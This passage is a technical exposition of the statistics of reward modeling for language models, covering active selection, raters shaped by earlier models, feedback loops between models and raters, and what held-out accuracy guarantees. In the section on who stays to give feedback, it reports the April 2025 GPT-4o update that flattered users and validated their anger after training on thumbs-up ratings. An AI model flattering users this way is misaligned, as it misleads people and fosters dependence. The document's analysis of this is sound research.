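The first theorem of Beygelzimer and colleagues guarantees that the weighted loss approaches the true expected loss for every model in a finite class, whether or not any of the models is correct. Its proof also uses a martingale, built from the differences between each example's weighted loss and the expected loss. The selection probabilities must stay above some minimum $p_{\min}$, and the theorem may require up to $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary learning. With a minimum of 0.2, this factor is 50, far more than the actual loss of precision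 in the example.

A developer who always picks the most uncertain queries cannot use this method, because all other queries have a selection probability of zero. Adding some random choices solves the problem if the developer records the selection probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the examples in the stream are i.i.d., so it does not help with repeated raters or drift.

When the language model writes new responses, the relevant probabilities are those of the responses. Wu and colleagues show that if a policy comes from a reward between 0 and 1 and a penalty that keeps it close to the original policy, no response becomes more or less likely by a factor of more than $e^\eta$, where a higher $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Weights that restore the original mix of responses are therefore also at most $e^\eta$. This bound is about 2.7 for $\eta=1$ but about 22,000 for $\eta=10$, where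 a few heavily weighted comparisons could dominate the fit.

Removing the bias does not always produce a better model. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, study a developer who picks $M$ examples from a pool of $N$ without replacement. Plain importance weights are biased in this setting, because each pick changes what is left in the pool. Their corrected weight for the $m$-th pick is

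$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the developer picked that example. If every remaining example is equally likely, all the weights are 1. When a developer picks 1,000 examples from 10,000 and the first pick was twice as likely as under random selection, its weight is 0.55.

In linear regression, these weights improved predictions on new data. For small neural networks that classify images, they removed the bias in the estimated loss but made the trained models slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. Neural networks overfit, so the training loss understates the loss on new data. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the training loss too high. The weights remove only the second error, so it no longer offsets the first.

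These networks had about 80,000 parameters and were trained on very few labels. A reward model with fixed features and many comparisons per feature is closer to the linear case, where weighting should help. A large network trained end to end could behave more like the image classifiers.

### Active selection compared with random selection

For recent language models, active selection may not be worth these complications. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random selection under the same labeling budget in online DPO, where the model being trained writes new responses at every step. The experiments used four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, with prompts from two public datasets on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The active method chose the prompts for which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then the response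 pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model.

Active selection did not consistently improve the trained model's win rate against the starting model. With Qwen3-1.7B, active and random selection did about equally well under one strong judge, but active selection did worse under GPT-5-mini. A full cycle of selecting queries and updating the model took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's responses are already so informative that a random sample is enough.

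Active selection showed the clearest benefit with Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training. Under one judge, the model's average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection and rose by 0.1 with active selection. The random-selection results had a standard deviation of 15.9 points across runs, so a few failed runs seem to account for most of the difference.

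Das and colleagues obtained better results with active selection than with random selection. In their experiment with GPT-2, a reward model trained on an actively chosen 5 percent of the data was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 percent. With Gemma-2B and a public Anthropic dataset, the policy from active selection beat the one from random selection in 60 percent of cases. But they selected from a fixed pool of existing pairs, and in the Gemma experiment they deliberately filled more than half of the pool with pairs of nearly equal reward.

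Das and colleagues select pairs whose reward gap is uncertain, while the rule that Oh and colleagues tested prioritizes pairs in which the model already strongly favors one response. Labels for such pairs usually provide little information about the size of the gap. The negative result therefore may not extend to other methods or to larger models. In both studies, the labels came from classifiers, reward models or language models instead of people. Neither study measured the error in the estimated reward parameters or checked the coverage of confidence intervals.

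Random selection in online DPO is also adaptive, because the responses come from a model trained on earlier labels, but the dependence is simple. If the developer updates the model only between batches, the queries within a batch are i.i.d. given the earlier batches, so the developer can calculate ordinary error bars for each batch and combine them as described above.

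## Raters whose judgments were shaped by earlier models

When a developer chooses queries based on earlier answers, a rater's answer to each query still follows the original reward. The martingale argument relies on this, because it requires each deviation $V_i$ to have mean zero given the past. The argument fails if earlier models have changed how raters answer. A rater who has spent a year reading a chatbot's long replies may have come to expect them, and another may ask the chatbot which response to pick.

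Suppose the original reward predicts that a share $p_i$ of raters would choose the first response to query $i$, and earlier models have changed this share to $p_i+h_i$. The deviation from the original reward is then

$$V_i=h_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where only $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero given the past. The $\varepsilon_i$ partly cancel, but the $h_i$ can add up. If people originally split evenly between long and short responses, random choice gives the number of wins for long responses in 10,000 comparisons a standard deviation of 50. A constant shift of 0.05 adds 500 wins. Importance weights don't help, because they correct the mix of queries, and here the answer to each query has changed.

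Earlier models can have this effect by supplying labels, changing raters' standards, or changing which users give feedback. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than comparing AI responses, so it is better evidence that these effects can occur than of how large they are in preference data.

### Shifts that do not average out

If exposure to a model pushed some raters toward long responses and others toward short ones, independently of one another, the effects would cancel as the number of raters grew. But raters who have all used the same popular model probably share much of its influence. Suppose exposure changes everyone's probability of choosing the long response, originally 0.5, by the same unknown amount, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. If $n$ different raters answer once each, the variance of the observed share is

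$$0.05^2+\frac{0.2475}{n}.$$

More labels reduce only the second term. The typical error is 0.071 with 100 labels and about 0.05 with either 10,000 or a million. A developer who assumed independence would report a standard error of 0.005 for 10,000 labels, a tenth of the actual error. All the raters form a single group with a correlation of 0.01, so 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of 99, and adding more labels can't raise it above 100. An error of 0.05 in the share corresponds to an error of 0.2 in the reward gap.

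The raters are still exchangeable, and their shared shift plays the same role as the coin drawn from the bag. The dataset contains only one draw of that shift, so grouping the comparisons by rater or prompt can't reveal it. To detect it, the developer needs raters with different exposure to earlier models.

### Labels made with a model's help

Earlier models influence raters most directly when raters ask a language model for the answer. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured this about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for 46 summaries of medical abstracts. A classifier trained on ChatGPT's summaries and on human ones from 2019 attributed 21 of the 46 to a language model, or 15 with a stricter threshold. *Prevalence and prevention of large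 language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up, estimated the share at about 30 percent. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

More recent figures vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a language model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. In groups of about 50, they flagged 8 percent of participants on the research platform Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. When they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5 percent of using a language model, and 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

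Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a more reassuring study, which found very little evidence of AI agents on most survey platforms. Mechanical Turk stood out, with signs of chatbots in 16 percent of its data. The study looked for automated respondents, so it doesn't rule out people who paste in a chatbot's text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen answers from language models.

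All these measurements concern written text. Raters comparing responses only have to click, so a chatbot would save them no writing, although it could save them from reading two long responses. Xu and Malkin's multiple-choice results suggest that many suspected chatbot users chose their own answers, but carelessly. Only 67 percent of them passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91 percent of the others, even though every chatbot the researchers tried passed it.

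Raters who copy a model's answers can shift the fitted reward gaps in one direction, whereas careless clicks mostly shrink them. Suppose people are evenly split between long and short responses, but a popular chatbot picks the long one 80 percent of the time. If raters take 30 percent of their labels from it, long responses win 59 percent of comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.36 instead of zero. Hiring more raters who consult the same chatbot does not reduce this error.

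Some developers themselves show raters a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects judgments about which themes appear in a conversation, in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts from discussions about COVID-19 vaccination. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels. When raters could see those labels, this rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on the display. The share that all five chose rose from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent.

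Annotators who follow the same suggestions will agree more whether or not the suggestions are right. A vendor that uses agreement between raters as a quality check would still have considered this an improvement. The assisted labels also make the model look better. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

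In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who liked AI less were more likely to correct a model's wrong labels, and they were more accurate overall. How much earlier models shift raters' judgments may therefore depend on whom a vendor recruits. Developers of reward models already have to set rules about annotators' use of language models. The annotator guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models trained on human and AI preferences, addressed such use.

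### Exposure that changes raters' own judgments

Banning assistance doesn't help if raters' own opinions have changed. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 set up to argue for one side. In a survey afterward, 45 percent of those who wrote with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction.

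If exposure raised the share of raters choosing one of two responses from 35 to 45 percent, the reward gap between the responses would change by 0.42. But the experiment used a deliberately one-sided assistant and measured opinions only once, shortly after the task. A less one-sided assistant might have less influence in one session but more over a year of use.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a loop from people to a model and back to people. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, although the correct share was half. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65 percent of new sets as "more sad". Another group then made 300 judgments each and saw the network's answer after every one. The share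 of "more sad" among their initial answers, given before they saw the network's, rose from 49.9 percent at baseline to an average of 56.3 percent during the interaction, and to 61.4 percent in the last block. A similar group that saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels of which 53 percent were "more sad", it gave that answer every time, since always choosing the more common label is the best prediction. A Bradley-Terry reward model would not exaggerate the bias this way, because it estimates the probability itself. But a language model trained to maximize the fitted reward could. If 53 percent of raters prefer long responses, the reward for length is slightly positive, and without a strong penalty for moving away from its starting behavior, the language model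 may learn to write long responses nearly all the time. Raters would then see far more long responses than their preferences would suggest.

People may also come to prefer AI after using it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Talking to the AI for five minutes made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a person. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Participants in these studies chose between partners rather than responses, but the random assignment makes it much easier to attribute the change to exposure.

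Chen and colleagues analyzed Chatbot Arena votes, which come from comparisons of AI responses. People who joined later cast harsher first votes, as one would expect if they had already used good chatbots elsewhere. However, the votes don't show how much each person had used chatbots, so other changes over the same months could also explain the difference.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold their choices in an ordinary preference-labeling task. Fifty people on Prolific picked the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not notice 91 percent of these swaps. The experiment did not measure whether their later preferences changed, but it suggests that raters might not notice if an assistant or interface replaced some of their choices.

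Wu also trained reward models on artificially corrupted labels. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels with the largest reward gaps, one model reversed 23 percent of its preferences. When Wu instead reversed the 30 percent with the smallest gaps, the model reversed 40 percent. Errors concentrated on close comparisons, where raters are probably easiest to influence, may therefore do more damage than one would expect from the overall error rate.

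### Who stays to give feedback

When ordinary users are the raters, a model can change the average judgment by driving some users away, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose half of 1,000 users choose the more agreeable response 70 percent of the time, and the other half, who prefer candor, choose it 30 percent of the time. Agreeable responses then win half of the comparisons. If the developer releases a more agreeable model and 200 of the users who prefer candor leave, agreeable responses win 55 percent. The fitted reward gap rises from zero to 0.2 in favor of agreeable responses, and the next model will probably be even more agreeable.

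Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, present a method for using this kind of feedback. Users know best what they wanted, but nobody checks whether they read both responses. In the proposed model, user $j$ chooses the response from language model A with probability

$$\frac12+\eta_j\Big(p-\frac12\Big),$$

where $p$ is the share of the whole population that would prefer A's response and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If A is the better model and wins 70 percent of the time among attentive users, a user who chooses it 60 percent of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The developer discards the answers of users with low scores.

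In this model, each user's attentiveness is constant and the scores come from one fixed distribution, which leaves out the possibility that an earlier release drove some users away. The filter could make the selection worse. A careful user who finds the two models equally good will choose A half the time, just like someone who clicks at random, so the developer would discard the answers of both. If A's advantage comes from being agreeable, the filter removes users who do not value that. Cai and Li acknowledge the related ambiguity that different combinations of attentiveness and population preference can produce exactly the same choices.

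In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favor more agreeable responses. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update after a trial with a small number of users gave positive results. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

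The users in the trial may have liked agreeable answers as much as the users whose ratings shaped the model, in which case the trial could not reveal the problem. But the episode is not evidence that users left or that their standards changed, and it was probably too short for either. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help, but only users who stay can report long-term satisfaction. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, in which sycophantic AI increased users' trust, preference and dependence. If such users are also more likely to return, surveys of long-term satisfaction will overrepresent them. To check for this, a developer would have to compare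 the past choices of users who left with those of users who stayed.

### When each model influences the next round's raters

A developer usually repeats the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward and releasing a model. Suppose raters originally assign a reward of 1 to some feature, such as a detailed explanation. In each later round, their reward is 1 plus 0.2 times the reward that the previous model learned. If every fit is exact, the raters' reward follows

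$$r_t=1+0.2\,r_{t-1},\qquad r_0=0.$$

The feature's weight rises from 1 to 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and so on toward 1.25. When two responses differ only in this feature, the share of raters who prefer the response with the feature rises from 73 to 78 percent.

Every fit in this sequence can be accurate for its own round. If the answers are independent given the earlier rounds, Lemma 3.1 gives a valid error bar for that round's reward. But only the first fit estimates the original value of 1. The changes between rounds quickly become small because the model and the raters have adapted to each other, though a developer might take the small changes as a sign that the model has learned what people want.

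In principle, the developer could work backward to the original reward. Dividing the second change, 0.04, by the first, 0.2, gives a feedback strength of 0.2. But if each fit has a standard error of 0.05, the second change has a standard error of 0.07, which is larger than the change. Once the rewards have settled, the developer can't recover the original reward even from perfect fits, because a settled reward of 1.25 could come from an original reward of 1 with a feedback strength of 0.2 or from 0.625 with a strength of 0.5. The raters may also have used other companies' chatbots before the developer's first round, so earlier models may already have shaped their judgments.

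Research on models that change their own data is called performative prediction, and a resting point like 1.25 is called performatively stable. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) cautions that convergence to a stable point does not by itself quantify uncertainty, because estimation errors also pass through the feedback loop. In the example, this increases the long-run standard error by only 2 percent, but a feedback strength of 0.8 would increase it by 67 percent. Convergence isn't certain either. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard theorem requires small changes in the reward model to have small effects on the data, but reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a very different language model.

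The original preferences can even disappear. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyze a loop in which users pick their favorite of several outputs and the developer trains the next model on those picks. Users' preferences then move toward the average features of what that model produces. When there are two outputs, users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If the developer trains only on users' picks, any output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' preferences eventually takes over.

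Mixing enough fixed reference data into every round prevents this collapse. Wei and colleagues prove that the system then approaches a single equilibrium from any starting point, so the outcome does not depend on what users originally wanted. At the equilibrium, users' preferences equal the average features of the model's outputs, which the developer influences by choosing the reference data. These conclusions depend on the assumed rule for how preferences change. In the simpler example above, the original reward always keeps some influence because the raters start from it in each round and then add the effect of the last model.

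### Panels, anchor queries and records of exposure

One way to estimate the original reward is to recruit a panel of people who have not used the models in question. Such people are becoming hard to find, and they probably differ from users in age, occupation and interests. Any difference between their answers and those of users could therefore come from those traits rather than from exposure to the models. Panel members may also have picked up habits from a model indirectly. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people have started to use more of the words that are especially common in language models' output.

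Assigning exposure at random avoids comparing different kinds of people. A developer could randomly assign half of a panel to use the latest model for a month and the other half to use an older one, then ask both groups the same stored queries. As with stored queries in two waves, detecting a shift of 5 percentage points takes about 800 independent answers per group. If each person answers 20 queries and the correlation within raters is 0.05, each group needs 78 people. The developer can then subtract the estimated shift from the main data. The remaining error of about 0.025 depends on the panel's size, so collecting more ordinary comparisons does not reduce it.

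The experiment measures only the difference between the two models' effects during that month, so anything both groups absorbed earlier cancels out. If a quarter of the people with the older model use the latest one at home, the measured difference will be a quarter too small. The groups also have to be large enough to reveal slow changes in taste within a month, whereas the feedback that matters to a developer may take years.

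Anchor queries, the stored queries that a developer repeats in every wave, can reveal a shift among paid raters but can't by themselves distinguish exposure from other causes of drift. They work best with close calls, because a change of 0.2 in the reward gap moves a 50 percent share by 5 points but a 95 percent share by less than 1. Close calls are also the noisiest, which is why *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons where people strongly preferred one response. Those comparisons are sensible for testing a model but would make poor anchors. Cai and Li consider repeated questions unsuitable for ordinary users, since a platform can't control what users ask or require them to answer again.

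Developers can also record which models each rater uses, how often, and whether a model helped with the label. If exposure varies, a reward model could use these records to predict what less exposed raters would choose. But without random assignment, the prediction can be wrong, because heavy users may have liked a model's style before they ever tried it. Self-reports are also unreliable. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's Prolific groups denied using a language model, including the four people out of 50 whom the researchers flagged in the basic version of the survey. The researchers flagged none of the 50 people in a group they had asked not to use AI, which is encouraging, but the difference could easily be chance.

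### Whether the original reward is the right target

Learning from earlier models can also improve raters' judgments. Someone who has learned from a chatbot how to recognize a security flaw will compare two pieces of code more competently. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After people had worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their independent estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with a biased algorithm shifted their estimates in the direction of its bias.

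Whether a shift in raters' judgments counts as an error depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. If raters extend the developer's own judgment, the target is the developer's standard, and exposure to earlier models does harm only when it makes raters apply that standard less faithfully. The developer can check this by labeling some of the queries itself.

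When raters judge facts, such as which answer is correct, their labels are meant to match the truth, so learning from an accurate model improves them. But ten raters who learned the same mistake from one model provide little more evidence than one of them, so the developer needs some labels from independent sources.

If raters have the authority to decide how a model should behave, the target in the example could be 1 or 1.25. Someone who thinks people's current preferences should count, however they arose, will choose 1.25, which the latest round of comparisons estimates well. Someone who thinks a company should not gain approval by changing its users' tastes will choose 1, and estimating it requires data from raters less exposed to earlier models. An intermediate view would accept only the changes that people endorse on reflection.

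Asking raters which changes they endorse is difficult because they often don't know what influenced them. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, only about a fifth of those who disagreed with the assistant's view thought the assistant had affected their argument. Glickman and Sharot's participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had the same measured influence.

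## What accuracy on held-out comparisons guarantees

Developers judge a reward model mainly by its held-out accuracy. They set some comparisons aside before training, then measure the share in which the fitted model scores the rater's choice higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) follows several earlier papers in using this share to measure generalization, with half credit for ties. Held-out accuracy has its own guarantee, which assumes much less about raters than Lemma 3.1 does but covers only new comparisons that resemble the test set.

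### Hoeffding's bound for a fixed model

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and tests it on $n$ comparisons. Let $\hat a$ be the share it predicts correctly, and let $a$ be its accuracy on the whole population of comparisons that the developer cares about. If the test comparisons are independent draws from that population, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

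$$P\big(|\hat a-a|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives a margin of $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is 0.030 for 2,000 comparisons. If the model predicts 1,500 of them correctly, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its accuracy on the population is between 72 and 78 percent. The usual normal approximation gives a narrower margin of 0.019 here, but Hoeffding's bound holds at every sample size.

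The proof uses independence in one step. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the model predicts comparison $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. For any positive number $s$, independence makes the expected value of $e^{s\sum_i(A_i-a)}$ equal to a product of $n$ expected values, each at most $e^{s^2/8}$ because $A_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The chance that $\hat a$ exceeds $a$ by at least $\varepsilon$ is then at most $e^{ns^2/8-sn\varepsilon}$, and choosing $s=4\varepsilon$ gives $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound applies to the chance that $\hat a$ falls below $a$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and adding the two gives the factor of 2. If the comparisons are independent but come from different distributions, the bound still holds for the average accuracy over those distributions.

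The proof needs no Bradley-Terry model and allows raters to disagree or contradict themselves, because $A_i$ records only whether the model's order agrees with the rater's choice. For the same reason, we can learn little from accuracy about the size of reward gaps. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, fitting to different sets of pairs gave four different rewards. All four rank A above B and B above C, so each has an accuracy of 82 percent when the three pairs are equally common. No reward can be more accurate, because the remaining errors come from the raters' disagreement.

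In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) rescaled a reward model's scores separately for each rater, which changed the gaps between scores but not the order of the responses. Accuracy stayed at 68.3 percent, while the average loss on held-out comparisons fell by 5.7 percent. Raj also cites measurements by Rezk and colleagues, in which reward models' accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with the accuracy of the policies trained on them.

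The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the model before looking at the test results. If a developer tries 100 models on the same 2,000 comparisons and keeps the best one, the margin that covers all of them is 4.6 points instead of 3.0. Many test sets have fewer than 2,000 comparisons, which also widens the margin. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses between 915 and 2,332 test comparisons from each of four public datasets, which gives margins between 4.5 and 2.8 points. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a reward model predicted people's choices on mathematics prompts with 87.5 percent accuracy, but the test used only 120 comparisons, so the margin is 12 points.

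### Two thousand comparisons from ten raters

In the invented dataset, a developer could hold out 10 of the 50 raters and test on their 2,000 comparisons. Hoeffding's margin of 3 points then applies to new comparisons from the same ten people, provided that each person's comparisons are independent draws. For new raters, the sample size is ten, with each rater's accuracy as one observation, and the margin is 43 points. It is this wide because the bound must hold even if the model is always right about some raters and always wrong about others.

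A less extreme assumption is that accuracy varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten raters and an average accuracy of 75 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is then about 7.5 points. Unlimited further comparisons from the same ten people would reduce it only to 7.2 points, for the same reason that they cannot raise the effective sample size without limit.

Cross-validation lets all 50 raters contribute to the test. The developer divides them into five groups of ten and, for each group, trains a model on the other four groups and tests it on that one. The margin falls to about 3 points, though this figure is approximate because the five models share most of their training data.

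### Random splits and splits by rater, prompt or date

If the developer picks test comparisons at random, most raters contribute to both training and testing. With a fifth of the invented dataset held out, each rater has about 160 training comparisons and 40 test comparisons. If these 50 people happen to like long answers more than most people do, the model will learn that preference, and its test accuracy will be higher as a result.

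Prompts raise the same problem. If a developer held out a random fifth of MultiPref's answers, 99 percent of those answers would be to queries that someone else had also answered in the training data. The table shows what a developer can learn from each way of splitting the data.

| Held-out comparisons | What their accuracy estimates | What limits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | Accuracy on new comparisons from the same raters, prompts and dates | Number of test comparisons |
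| Everything from some raters | Accuracy for new raters whom the vendor recruits in the same way | Number of held-out raters |
| Everything on some prompts | Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind | Number of held-out prompts |
| Everything from the latest wave | Accuracy after the change from the earlier waves to this one | A single change between waves |

Testing on new raters and new prompts at once requires discarding some of the data. Suppose the developer reserves a fifth of the raters and a fifth of the prompts, and the raters are spread evenly over the prompts. Only 4 percent of the comparisons then involve both a reserved rater and a reserved prompt and can be used for testing. Another 64 percent involve neither and can be used for training. The developer has to drop the remaining 32 percent because they involve one but not the other.

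Splitting the data by date most closely imitates how developers use a reward model, since they train on past comparisons and apply the model later. Keswani and colleagues used such a split in their study of kidney-allocation choices. But even a test on 5,000 comparisons from a second wave gives little evidence about accuracy in a third.

### Models that learn the annotator

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that the choice of split can matter a great deal. They trained BERT, an early language model, on three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. Adding a code for the worker to each example raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions from 84 workers. BERT could also learn to recognize workers from their writing, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive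 workers in another dataset, CommonsenseQA.

Geva and his coauthors then held out five less productive workers at a time. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of workers was lower than with random splits of the same size, by 12 to 23 points. The 23-point figure is imprecise because it comes from a test set of only about 44 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the cases.

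To check whether the held-out workers had just written harder questions, the researchers held out one productive worker at a time, then moved up to 30 percent of that worker's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of them rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT had scored lower because it hadn't been trained on that worker's writing. Accuracy hardly changed for the third dataset, MNLI, which has many more examples.

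Those workers wrote the text that BERT classified, whereas raters usually choose between responses that language models wrote. A reward model's input therefore contains less information about who the rater is, unless raters also write the prompts.

Tests on preference data have found smaller differences. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a single Bradley-Terry model for all users and tested it on both known and new users. Its accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts was 63.2 percent for known users and 64.3 percent for new ones. On Chatbot Arena votes, its accuracy was 80.3 percent for known users and 78.1 percent for new ones. But an existing reward model, tested without further training, showed a similar drop, from 80.3 to 76.9 percent, so the new users' votes were probably harder to predict. Each run on the Arena data had only 571 test comparisons, too few to establish a difference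 of 2 points.

These results are encouraging for pooled reward models, which have no input that identifies the rater. They may not hold for a dataset in which a few raters supply most of the comparisons. A developer can check by training the same model under both kinds of split, as *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) does for models that forecast people's corrections.

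Some developers of reward models already split their data by rater. Raj trained a reward model on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries wrote prompts and rated the responses of 21 language models. The model correctly predicted 64.0 percent of 5,402 comparisons from 278 held-out participants. Even if each participant counts as a single observation, and assuming each made the same number of comparisons, Hoeffding's margin is about 8 percentage points.

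### What reward models memorize

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines how predictions change when a comparison is in the training data. It uses about 57,900 comparisons from 1,396 people in PRISM and 137,000 from about 770 people in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released. The Community Alignment raters are English speakers in India and the United States. In both datasets, the raters also wrote nearly all the prompts.

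For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model, with 1 billion parameters, on 25 different subsets. They kept each user's comparisons together, so that every user was in the training data for 20 subsets and held out of the other five. A comparison's memorization score is

$$\bar p_{\text{in}}-\bar p_{\text{out}},$$

where $\bar p_{\text{in}}$ is the average probability that the models assign to the rater's actual choice after training on it, and $\bar p_{\text{out}}$ is the average when they have not trained on it. The researchers then used a small neural network to predict these scores from features of the comparison, such as differences in length and tone, and from the datasets' records about users and responses. These features explained 39 percent of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33 percent in Community Alignment.

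In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the responses. The reward models had learned to favor responses from generally popular models. When a rater rejected such a response, the reward models' predictions were moderately worse on comparisons they had trained on and much worse on unseen ones. The reward models also relied on length, so they predicted unseen choices well when the rater preferred the longer response, but had to memorize many of the comparisons in which the rater preferred the shorter one. Relying on these patterns raises accuracy on a test set with responses from the same 21 models, even if the raters are new, but might not if the responses come from other models.

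Clear preferences were also easy to memorize. Training made the reward models much more confident about the clear preferences in the training data, but improved their performance little on clear preferences outside it. In PRISM, the training loss included the strength of each preference, which may explain part of this result. Community Alignment has no strength ratings, but the same pattern appeared there when the researchers estimated strength from other users' choices.

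The result most relevant to collection dates comes from Community Alignment, where the reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and other users in English proficiency or choice of topics. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them were recruited in a second wave, which aimed to add less educated people. About 13 percent of all users were second-wave recruits with at most a secondary education. Only 2 percent had the same education but joined in the first wave, and 1 percent joined in the second wave with more education.

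Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as memorization of the collection wave. But wave and education coincide almost completely, so the study can't separate their effects. Less educated users may have different preferences, or the second wave may have differed in some way unrelated to education. The results also don't show how a model trained only on the first wave would perform on the second. Each subset left out about a fifth of the users, so the models had still trained on most of the second wave when they did badly on its held-out members. Without any data from that wave, they might have done even worse.

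The study also doesn't show how much a random split would overstate accuracy. Because the researchers held out whole users, the memorization score combines the effect of training on a comparison with the effect of training on the same person's other comparisons. A random split removes only the first effect. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that differences between users matter little, because the scores vary much more within users than between them.

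The training procedure probably increased memorization. Accuracy on unseen comparisons peaked after one pass through the data, at 65 percent for PRISM and 72 percent for Community Alignment. The researchers made three passes to study memorization, which reduced accuracy to 63 and 69 percent. Each held-out average also covers only five models, so scores for single comparisons are noisy. A smaller experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

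### New kinds of prompts

Holding out prompts from one dataset tests a reward model on prompts of the same kind, but users may ask for something else. Pukdee and colleagues tested four reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. This involved a larger shift, because three of the models had trained on other datasets. The table lists each model's accuracy, connectivity and typical learned reward gap.

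| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward gap | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% | 10.8 | 0.00033 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 10.5 | 0.00009 |
| SHP | 78.4% | 8.8 | 0.00151 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 11.3 | 0.00090 |

Training on the matching dataset raised accuracy by between 4 and 8 points, more than the margin Hoeffding's inequality gives for 2,000 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the weakest results to the emphasis on safety in the first two datasets. But the test labels came from another reward model, so the table measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

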